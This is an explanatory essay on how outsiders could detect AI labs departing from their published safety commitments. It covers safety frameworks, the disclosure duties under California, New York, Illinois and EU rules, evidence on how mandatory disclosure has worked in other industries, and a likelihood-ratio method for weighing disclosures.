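# Which AI Lab Disclosures Would Reveal Drift from Stated Safety Commitments

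## What AI labs promise, what they publish and what counts as drift

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI lab, a company that develops advanced AI models, about how it will handle the dangers of its technology. A lab might promise to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, or to hold back a model until certain protections are in place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all made such promises. They also publish documents about their conduct, partly by choice and partly because the law now requires it.

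A lab drifts when its conduct or rules move away from a safety commitment it has stated, whether or not it announces the change. (AI researchers also use "drift" for changes in a model's values, but here it refers to the organisation.) To detect drift, an outsider has to know what the lab promised and then find a document that would show a departure from the promise. Finding such a document is usually harder, because the lab writes nearly all of the documents.

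### How a safety framework works

Most of the promises an outsider can check are in a lab's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in 2023. The practice spread after leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and most of today's frameworks stem from that promise. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, counts 20 signatories and places the Seoul text among the least demanding of the nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes it compared. All nine have the same core: developers write and publish a framework, and assess and reduce each model's risks.

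A framework has four linked parts. The first is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. For a lab worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold might be that the model gives a person with a biology degree substantial help in producing a known pathogen.

The lab then tests the model, since nobody can tell from looking at it whether it has that ability. The lab can ask the model a fixed set of questions, or pay specialists to try to get dangerous instructions out of it, which is called red-teaming. It can also run an uplift study, which compares how one group of people does on a task with the model's help and how another group does without it.

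If the model reaches the threshold, the framework requires a safeguard. Typical safeguards are filters on the model's answers, access for vetted users only, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Finally, someone with authority decides whether to continue training, release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

The most detailed public template for this chain is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act. A lab that signs it must define its thresholds in terms of measurable capabilities, and at least one threshold must always lie above anything its model has reached. The lab must also leave a safety margin, because a test may miss some of what the model can do, the model may improve after the test, and users may find ways around the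 safeguards. The lab may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold or recall the model.

The Code also calls for lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, such as whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power. Without such a rule, a framework may apply only just before release, when the lab's own staff may have worked with the model for months.

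### The documents and their readers

The lab writes its framework, publishes it on its website and revises it from time to time. Three other kinds of document describe what the lab did.

A system card, which some labs call a model card, is a public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that a lab publishes on or near the day it releases the model. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a large lab that deploys a new model must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the part that outside evaluators played and the other steps it took under its framework. It may do so in a system card. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the duty does not cover a model used only inside the lab, however heavily staff use it.

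A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from all of a lab's models, including unreleased ones. Its timing doesn't depend on any single release. The lab writes the report and may publish it in full or with redactions. Separately, California requires large labs to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning a lab's use of its own models for research and engineering. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the lab sets. The statute exempts them from public records requests, and within the office only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

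An incident report describes a harmful or dangerous event. The lab normally writes it afterward and either publishes it or sends it to an authority in confidence. California's reporting mechanism also accepts reports from members of the public. The state office keeps individual reports confidential and, from 1 January 2027, must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. Readers of that yearly report could learn that incidents had occurred but not which labs had them.

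European regulators receive a fuller document than the public does. A lab that has signed the Code must give the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for advanced models, a Model Report, which resembles a system card. The Commission asks for a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail, all relevant test results, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Only national security law can justify redactions. The American state laws let labs redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but the lab must describe what it removed and why, so far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

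### Five kinds of drift

Suppose a lab promises in its framework that an outside team will test the safeguards for four weeks before the lab releases any model that reaches the biological threshold. The lab could move away from that promise in five ways.

- *Rewriting*: the lab weakens or removes the text of the commitment. In the next version of the framework, "an outside team will test" becomes "an outside team may test".
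- *Breach*: the text stands and the lab's conduct departs from it. The lab releases a model after nine days of outside testing because a rival has announced a launch.
- *Narrowed reading*: the text stands, but the lab interprets it to require less. The lab hires two of its former employees as consultants and counts them as the outside team.
- *Uncovered activity*: risky work takes place where the commitment does not apply. Three thousand of the lab's engineers use the model for five months before any outsider tests it, because the promise concerns only release.
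- *Resource shortfall*: the lab does not provide the staff, computing power or time needed to keep the commitment. The lab cuts the group that supports outside testers from twelve people to two, and the testers spend most of their four weeks waiting for access.

A single case can involve several of these kinds of drift. A lab short of staff may skip a required test once, which is a breach, and then delete the requirement from the next version of its framework, which is rewriting. Distinguishing them is still useful because the evidence for each is in a different place. Comparing two versions of a framework is enough to reveal rewriting. Finding a breach requires comparing the framework with a record of what the lab did, and a resource shortfall may not appear in any safety document.

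Uncovered activity is the easiest of the five to dispute. A lab could fairly object that it never promised anything about internal use, so it hasn't departed from a promise. That objection is right if the lab has always worked that way, because the promise was weak from the start and there has been no drift. The objection is weaker if the activity grew after the lab made the promise. If a lab used unreleased models for small experiments when it wrote its framework, and two years later runs most of its engineering on them, the framework now covers a much smaller share of the danger.

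### When a change is an improvement

A new version of a framework is not by itself evidence of drift. Frameworks need to change because tests go out of date and new models gain abilities that the old version didn't list. SB 53 requires large labs to review their frameworks at least once a year, and the European Code requires signatories to keep theirs at least at the state of the art.

What separates a justified revision from drift is whether the new rule protects at least as well against the danger that the old rule addressed. The Code contains a standard close to this one. It asks regulators to give credit to a lab that can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means. The burden falls on the lab, which holds the evidence. To meet it, the lab would have to show:

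- the old and new wording, and the danger that the old wording addressed;
- evidence that the new rule deals with that danger at least as well;
- whether it kept the old rule up to the day it changed it;
- what later finding would prove the change a mistake.

California's statute requires a lab that makes a material change to publish "a justification" but lets the lab decide what the justification contains. The Code requires more. Each update needs a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. At least every 12 months, the lab must also assess whether the framework suits the risks of its models now and over the coming year (adequacy) and, separately, whether the lab has followed the framework (adherence). The adherence assessment must cover every instance of non-adherence since the last assessment and the reasons for it. Without such an account, a lab could break a rule in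 March and delete it in April, and a reader of the April version would see no sign of the breach.

Suppose the invented lab cuts its outside test from four weeks to two. It has a good case that the change is an improvement if it publishes records showing that testers found every serious flaw in its last six models within eight days, and commits to returning to four weeks if the shorter test misses a flaw. If it writes only that the new period "reflects evolving industry practice", it has given no evidence about the danger, and the change counts as drift.

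A harder case arises when the lab argues that its rivals release models with no outside test at all, and that holding back alone would let less careful companies take over the market. The change is still drift, even though the lab announced it openly, because the new rule gives less protection against the lab's own model. Calling it drift leaves open whether the lab was wrong to make the change, and the lab may be right that it is best for the world.

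A rule that a lab relaxes a week before a model would have triggered it deserves more scrutiny than one it relaxes a year ahead. Such timing doesn't prove a bad motive, since a lab often discovers that a rule is unworkable when it first has to apply it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the first of three American state laws that turn parts of this voluntary practice into legal duties. Its heaviest obligations fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its handling of risk from internal use.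 If a lab materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The statute also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

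All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A lab's promises about other matters, such as its users' mental health, fall outside the statute unless the lab's framework includes them.

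New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a final version early in 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes the final version as closer to California's law. The RAISE Act's terms appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to act, with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

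The European Code, by contrast, is voluntary, and the fines come from the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a lab that adheres to the Code complies with the Act, so the lab doesn't have to prove compliance another way.

| | Published | Sent to an authority in confidence | Deadlines | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
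| **California, SB 53** | Framework; changes with a justification; risk summaries for each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Framework changes: 30 days. Internal use: every 3 months or on the lab's own schedule. Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Framework; changes with a justification; risk summaries for each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Framework changes: 30 days. Internal use: every 3 months or on an agreed schedule. Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
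| **Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act** | Framework; changes with a justification; risk summaries for each new model; redacted audit report | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Framework changes: 30 days. Audit report: 30 days after receipt. Internal use: every 3 months or on an agreed schedule. Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
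| **EU Code of Practice and AI Act** | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, as necessary | Full framework; Model Reports; serious incident reports | Framework and updates: 5 business days. Model Report: by market launch. Incidents: 2 to 15 days by severity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

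The California row describes SB 53 as Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, listed the same incident deadlines and penalty in July 2026. California may add more rules, since *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the governor told state agencies on 18 September to draw up AI safety regulations. SB 53 also directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. However, the statute does not apply where federal law preempts it, and CSIS notes that a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

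The deadlines for reporting an incident start at different points in California, New York and Europe. California gives a lab 15 days from when it discovers a "critical safety incident", a narrow legal category. New York gives it 72 hours, which can start earlier, once the lab has learned enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. In Europe, the deadline runs from when the lab becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The lab then has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must also submit a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

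The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a lab with a turnover of $10 billion, an EU fine of 3 percent would be $300 million, three hundred times California's maximum for one violation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the Commission can also demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a lab to reduce a risk. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table.

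These laws treat some of the five kinds of drift more strictly than others, and they are strictest about breach. In California and New York, a large lab that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, and the Illinois General Assembly included the same clause in its bill. Rewriting remains lawful in all three states if the lab publishes the new text and a justification on time, because each lab chooses its own thresholds. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to prefer vague or modest promises, which are harder to break. The European Code leaves labs less room, because a signatory has to justify why its thresholds keep the risk acceptable.

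A lab could violate the ban on misleading statements if it reads a commitment narrowly and announces that it complied without disclosing that interpretation. The dispute would then mainly be about the good-faith exception. For activity that the commitments don't cover, the state laws require a lab's framework to address internal use, but the regular summaries go only to officials.

The state laws give resource shortfall the least attention. Only the Code addresses it directly, by requiring a signatory's management to oversee whether the people responsible for managing risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Illinois comes closest among the states because, from 2028, auditors must assess a lab's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of compliance have real authority, and the lab must publish a redacted copy of their findings.

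## When mandatory disclosure has changed behaviour in other fields

The American state laws and the European Code are based partly on the idea that a lab will keep its promises more carefully if outsiders can see what it does. Legislators have applied the same idea to banks, mines, restaurants, factories and water companies, and researchers have measured the results for decades. Some disclosure laws changed conduct a lot, while others hardly changed it at all.

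### The chain from publication to changed conduct

The leading account of why disclosure laws differ in their effects comes from a Harvard research project on transparency. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), which became a journal article in 2006, describes a chain that starts when a law makes a company publish something it would otherwise keep to itself. The people who might use the information have to notice it, understand it and act differently because of it. The company then has to notice their new behaviour, work out what prompted it and change its own conduct in the direction the lawmakers wanted.

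A 1975 law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires American banks to publish figures on their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Community groups used the figures to build public cases against banks that lent little to minorities or in inner cities, though borrowers did not use them to choose a bank. Regulators also weighed the figures when a bank asked for permission to merge, so banks that hoped to merge had a strong reason to care about them. Researchers observed that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied.

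Fung and colleagues call information "embedded" when it has become part of the routine decisions of both the people who receive it and the company that publishes it, and they regard this as the most important condition for success. People use information if they can understand it, if it helps them get something they already want, and if it reaches them at a time and place and in a format that suit the way they already choose. Similarly, the company's managers will respond if users' reactions affect something they care about, such as profit or reputation, and if they can detect those reactions and interpret them correctly. Sometimes managers act before users react, as when American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their emissions figures.

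A disclosure can also change behaviour without serving its purpose, in which case Fung and colleagues would say it has effects but is not effective. Congress required nutrition labels in order to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers mainly wanted to lose weight. Dieters who counted calories and ignored saturated fat gave food companies a muddled signal about what to sell.

They rated eight American disclosure systems by this standard.

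| Disclosure | Intended users | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company financial reports | Investors and analysts | Highly effective | Investors use them routinely, auditors and a regulator check them, and managers watch the share price |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Diners | Highly effective | The grade hangs in the window where diners make their choice |
| Mortgage lending figures | Community groups and regulators | Highly effective | Groups put pressure on banks, and regulators consider the data in merger decisions |
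| Nutrition labels | Shoppers | Moderately effective | Many shoppers don't understand them; companies added healthier products but kept the old ones |
| Toxic emissions | Regulators and environmental groups | Moderately effective | Regulators reacted but home buyers did not; some reductions existed only on paper |
| Chemical hazards at work | Workers and employers | Moderately effective | Workers found the safety sheets confusing, but some employers switched to safer chemicals |
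| Hospital report cards | Patients | Ineffective | Patients relied on doctors, friends and family, and the measures were unreliable |
| Advance notice of plant closings | Workers and communities | Ineffective | Sixty days was too short to find new work or change the decision |

These ratings are judgements, and the same four people assessed both how embedded each disclosure was and how well it had worked, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the studies behind the ratings are also less favourable than the ratings. One study of mortgage lending found the effect of the disclosure law hard to quantify and attributed part of the increase in lending to a strong economy and low interest rates. Studies that isolate a single link of the chain provide better evidence.

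### Do people read it and understand it?

Members of the public often don't read what companies disclose to them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, a 2014 paper by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement that buyers accept online, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. A minority that small has little influence on sellers, which undercuts the common defence of fine print that a few careful buyers keep sellers honest on behalf of everyone else.

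People who do read a disclosure may not understand it, and it may be inaccurate. Chemical manufacturers in the United States have to write safety sheets for the workers who handle their products. Fung and colleagues describe a test in which 91 unionised workers in Maryland understood about two thirds of the information on such sheets. In a later check of 150 sheets, only 11 percent were accurate in all four areas that researchers examined, including health effects and first aid.

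In a 2011 article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider used findings like these to argue against mandated disclosure in general. They argued that it requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to identify the right information, companies have to present it well, and readers have to absorb it and make a better decision, often about something they would rather leave to an expert. A single disclosure may be too long to take in, and people receive too many to attend to them all, even if each were short. In Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account, legislatures keep passing such laws anyway because disclosure rules look like action, cost the government little and offend few people.

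Their argument is strongest for disclosures that a layperson sees once, such as the papers a borrower signs for a mortgage. It is weaker for disclosures read by professionals who see the same kind of document every week, such as bank analysts, who don't need a financial report to be simple.

Even readers who receive and understand a disclosure can end up worse off. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in an experiment published in 2005. One group of students estimated the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Another group, the advisers, studied the jar closely and sent the estimators suggestions. When advisers earned more for an accurate estimate, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for a high estimate, they suggested about $20. When the estimators also learned that their advisers profited from high estimates,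 the advisers raised their suggestions to about $24. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

The researchers suggested that advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, or may have exaggerated more because they expected their advice to be discounted. The experiment used students playing for small sums, so it is a poor guide to how often companies would behave this way. But it shows that an honest disclosure of a conflict of interest can fail to protect the person who reads it.

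### Do intermediaries carry it?

If the public doesn't read a disclosure, a journalist, analyst, union or watchdog might read it for them. The best evidence that this can work comes from press releases by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces. Each year, OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee. In May 2009, the agency began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

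*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used that cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, except that OSHA was more likely to publicise the first. If other workplaces near the first one then improve more than those near the second, the publicity is the likely cause. Johnson's 2017 version reports that OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so managers could not aim for a penalty just below it, and that penalties did not bunch on either side. Regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 25 to 30 percentage points.

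After a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at others in the same sector within five kilometres. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection also became less common. Earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His 2017 version gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so this estimate depends heavily on the method, but the 73 percent figure appears in both versions.

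*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that workplaces improved after a press release in areas with strong unions but not in areas with weak ones. News coverage gave workers a better argument for safer conditions, but they also needed enough bargaining power to make refusal expensive for employers.

This case was easy for journalists to report because an inspector had already established the violation, and the agency had described it in plain language with a penalty attached. Journalists do less well when they have to interpret raw data. After American factories began to report their toxic emissions in pounds, journalists widely treated the weight as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters". According to Fung and colleagues, this encouraged managers to reduce the total weight of their emissions, even though the risk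 depended on how poisonous each chemical was and who was exposed to it.

### Does it reach a decision?

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law mainly about banking, required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, but public information can go unused for years, so the requirement offered a rare chance to test what happens when the same facts appear somewhere more useful. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to make this change with mines whose owners did not.

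*Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, Woody's commentary on an earlier version of the study, reports that this version covered 151 registered owners. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent at their mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 percent. The mines also became less productive, which suggests that the extra safety had a cost. Share prices and mutual fund holdings suggested that investors were the reason for the safety improvements. Another early version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that when a company disclosed an order about an imminent danger at a mine, it lost 0.39 percent of its value on average, or $39 million for a company worth $10 billion.

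This comparison is less well controlled than Johnson's, because mines with SEC-registered owners may have differed from the others in ways that also affected safety. Still, the result is hard to explain if all that matters is whether a fact is public. Investors read financial reports as part of their work, but few would look up a mine's safety record in a government database.

A 2008 study by Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found a similar pattern in drinking water. American water suppliers must give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of the drinking-water rules. Larger suppliers must mail it to every customer, while smaller ones may make it available in other ways. Bennear and Olmstead followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Requiring larger suppliers to mail the report reduced their violations by 30 to 44 percent, and their more serious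 health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

The water suppliers improved even though households usually can't switch suppliers. This also qualifies the theory of Fung and colleagues, who expect people to ignore information when they have no real alternative. Perhaps the suppliers' managers feared complaints and local politics, or disliked mailing bad news to everyone in town.

*Digitizing Disclosure* describes a third test, run with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, which already inspected restaurants and scored their hygiene. Once the scores appeared on Yelp, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. The researchers then added a warning to the pages of restaurants with poor scores only, and intentions to buy from them fell by another 9 percent. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to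 get a second one.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene also provides the most famous success story in this field and the most serious challenge to it. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county government reacted within weeks, and from 16 January 1998 it gave every restaurant a card with a letter grade after its inspection. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window.

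Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998, a period that included the introduction of hygiene grade cards. They reported that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than one with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent.

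The argument relied heavily on the hospital figures because higher scores could mean either that kitchens were cleaner or that inspectors had become more generous now that a bad grade could ruin a business. *Fudging the nudge*, a 2012 article by Ho, found grade inflation in San Diego, and the Transparency Policy Project, the research group behind the Harvard account, acknowledges some evidence that inspectors in Los Angeles grew more lenient over time. If fewer people were going to hospital, however, the kitchens had presumably become cleaner.

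Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the finding was published. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61 percent of the debates it identified. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider had once called the Los Angeles grades an "emblem of simplification".

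Ho and colleagues were designing an experiment with restaurant grades in Seattle, not trying to refute Jin and Leslie's study. They wanted to use hospital admissions as the main outcome, but were surprised to find that admissions fluctuated so much that even a 20 percent drop would be hard to detect. To find out how the original study had detected a drop in Los Angeles, they gathered hospital data for 1983 to 2009, where Jin and Leslie had used 1995 to 1999.

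The longer record revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It had struck the south of the state, mostly through contaminated eggs, and cases were already falling before the grades arrived. Neighbouring Orange County had never graded its restaurants in modern times, yet its salmonella rate followed almost the same path:

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 1999 |
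|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County, grades from January 1998 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County, no grades | 24.8 | 21.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then did a placebo test, which applies a study's method to a place where the treatment never happened. They ran the original statistical model on data from the other counties of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect of these imaginary grades was a drop of roughly 25 percent in foodborne admissions, about the same as the estimate for the real grades in Los Angeles.

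They also found a flaw in the model itself. Jin and Leslie had compared foodborne admissions with admissions for other digestive problems, in Los Angeles and elsewhere. A full comparison works in three steps:

1. Take the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles and subtract the change in the comparison area.
2. Do the same for other digestive admissions.
3. Subtract the second result from the first. What remains is the effect of the grades.

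Foodborne admissions fell by about 17 percent in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9 percent in both. This comparison leaves almost no effect to attribute to the grades. The original model, however, assumed that the two kinds of admission had followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. They had moved in opposite directions, so the model's average trend fitted neither, and Los Angeles seemed to have done much better than its neighbours on foodborne illness.

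Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same issue of the journal. They maintained that there was a decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but accepted that it was statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In a further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, the critics reported that adding two more years of earlier data removed the evidence of an effect even in the comparison that Jin and Leslie preferred.

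The critics have the better case. Spillover from Los Angeles cannot explain why salmonella in Orange County fell by 18 percent in 1996, more than a year before any grade card existed. But the critics have not proved that grades have no health benefit. In an earlier summary of their work, Ho and colleagues noted that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so a sound study could miss a substantial benefit. They also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Diners may well have responded to the grades, but the claim that their response made people healthier has lost its main support. That claim was the best reason to believe that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens.

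Losing the Los Angeles evidence also changes the Harvard ratings, because the high rating for restaurant grades depended on it. Of the systems that Fung and colleagues called highly effective, only financial reports and mortgage figures remain. In both cases, it was mainly professionals who read and acted on the disclosures, with a regulator backing them. Restaurant grades had seemed to prove that ordinary consumers could also use disclosures effectively if given a simple letter grade, but that example is now in doubt.

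### What carries over to AI labs

Few people will ever read an AI lab's safety framework, but the mortgage and financial cases suggest that disclosure can still work. A few competent readers can find a broken promise and tell everyone else, so the framework does not have to influence millions of shoppers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections therefore have less force here than they do for software licences.

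Those readers need someone with power over the lab. Community groups could threaten a bank's merger, and unions could make a refusal costly for an employer. Suppose a journalist discovers that a lab gave outside testers nine days when it had promised four weeks. If the story reaches only people who already distrust the lab, the lab can wait for it to pass. The lab would have more reason to change if the story reached a state attorney general, a large customer about to sign a contract, or engineers it can't easily replace. The mining study suggests putting the information where such people already look. A hospital group that buys access to a model might never open a system card, but its purchasing department could ask for the contract documents to list every departure from the lab's framework.

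The comparison is weaker on who establishes the facts. Government inspectors wrote the OSHA findings, the mine citations and the restaurant scores. AI labs mostly run their own tests and report the results themselves, so they are closer to the chemical manufacturers, who write their own safety sheets. Companies also write their own disclosures to investors, but auditors check them, accounting rules make them comparable, and the SEC can punish a company that lies. Even so, the energy company Enron hid enormous losses from its investors until it collapsed in 2001. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would bring AI disclosure a little closer to financial disclosure, though without a common set of measures.

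An AI lab may also respond to pressure from disclosure by promising less, because it can rewrite its own framework, whereas a restaurant owner has no power to change the hygiene code. The water and mining studies can't show how often labs would do this, because the companies in them did not set the rules they had to follow.

The new laws may also weaken over time. Fung, Graham and Weil examined 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and concluded that such systems were more likely to weaken than to improve. The ones that grew stronger had well-organised groups to represent users, benefited at least some of the companies that had to disclose, and produced information that people could understand. Community groups represented the users of mortgage disclosures. AI safety has some watchdogs and specialist journalists, but nothing yet on the scale of the analysts, brokers and auditors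 whose work depends on financial reports.

The largest difference is that the harm is rarer. Johnson could count violations at thousands of inspections. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, and two teams of economists still could not agree on whether the grades had reduced them. California's law is aimed at catastrophes, and if none occur, nobody will be able to tell from the record whether disclosure helped or the labs were lucky. An outsider who wants to know if a disclosure law is working will have to check the labs' conduct instead, such as whether the outside testers got their four weeks before the model was released.

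## How to test whether a disclosure could reveal drift

Suppose the lab that promised four weeks of outside testing releases its model with a system card that includes the sentence "External experts tested our safeguards before release." The lab could truthfully write that after four weeks of testing or after nine days, so a reader learns almost nothing from it about whether the lab kept its promise.

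A disclosure is evidence of drift only if it would probably look different had the lab drifted. To apply this test, an outsider imagines two versions of the lab, one that kept its commitment and one that drifted from it, and estimates how likely each is to produce the disclosure.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians write this comparison as a fraction called the likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio = chance of the disclosure if the lab has drifted ÷ chance of the disclosure if it has not*

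A ratio above 1 makes drift more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 gives no reason to change one's mind. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), an economic theory paper, uses the same ratio to define good, bad and neutral news. By that definition, a 200-page document that the lab would have published whether or not it had drifted is neutral news.

The ratio updates an estimate that the reader already has. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, and a 30 percent chance of drift means odds of 3 to 7:

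*new odds of drift = old odds of drift × likelihood ratio*

Suppose an outside assessor reports that the lab failed to meet a commitment. Suppose also that the assessor would report this 50 percent of the time if the lab had drifted and 5 percent of the time if it had not, because assessors sometimes misread a promise or a record. The report is then 10 times as likely if the lab has drifted, so it raises the odds of drift from 3:7 to 30:7, or from a 30 percent chance to about 81 percent.

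Counting labs gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such labs, 300 have drifted, and the assessor reports a failure at 150 of them. The assessor also wrongly reports a failure at 35 of the other 700. Of the 185 labs with a reported failure, 150, or 81 percent, have drifted.

The table starts from a 30 percent chance of drift each time. Its inputs are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| What the outsider sees | Chance if the lab has drifted | Chance if it has not | Likelihood ratio | New chance of drift |
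|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab publishes a system card | 95% | 98% | 0.97 | 29% |
| An assessor reports an unmet commitment | 50% | 5% | 10 | 81% |
| The same assessor reports none | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 18% |
| An assessor who sees little reports an unmet commitment | 10% | 5% | 2 | 46% |
| An assessor who sees little reports none | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 29% |

A lab would almost certainly publish a system card whether or not it had drifted, so publishing one moves the estimated probability of drift by less than one percentage point. A particular statement in the card may be far more informative, so it makes sense to test each statement separately.

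A clean report from the well-informed assessor lowers the chance of drift to 18 percent rather than zero, because half of the drifted labs would also get a clean report. If the lab gives the assessor only two days and a selection of its logs, a clean report is about as uninformative as the system card. An outsider therefore needs to know which problems the assessor could have found before relying on a statement that "an independent assessor found no problems".

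A reader who trusts the lab more might start from 10 percent, and the first assessor's bad report would raise that to 53 percent. The ratio is the same whatever the starting point, so readers who start from different estimates can still agree on which documents are worth reading.

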